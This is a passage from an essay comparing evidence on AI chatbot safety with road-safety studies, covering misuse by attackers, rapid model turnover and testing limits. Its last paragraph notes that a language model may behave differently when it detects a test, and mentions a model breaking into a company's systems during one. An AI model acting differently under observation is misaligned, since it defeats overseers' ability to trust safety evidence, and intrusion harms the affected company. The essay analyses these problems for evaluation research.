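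Deliberate misuse is a reason to run controlled tests before release, because testers can search for failures before attackers find them. People do misuse cars, by hanging weights on the steering wheel or putting stickers on road signs, but most crashes don't involve anyone who is trying to cause one. With chatbots, many people try to get dangerous output. Feng and colleagues could estimate a crash rate because they knew roughly how often dangerous situations arise in traffic. But an attacker looks for the worst case and can share it with others, so a failure that is rare in ordinary use may become common within days. Once a model is public, the company's logs are probably the only way to find out which methods attackers are using.

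AI models also change faster than most studies can follow. Waymo's statistics already combine several software versions, and OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. The trial of ChatGPT's emotional effects lasted 28 days, not counting recruitment and analysis. Rapid change is a problem for long trials and long observational studies, and it favours methods that researchers can repeat for each new model, such as OpenAI's replays of real conversations.

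Finally, a language model, unlike a car, may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. This weakens laboratory evidence that a model is safe and makes evidence from ordinary use more valuable. It weakens evidence of danger much less, because a model that breaks into a real company's systems during a test has harmed the company whether or not it detected the test.
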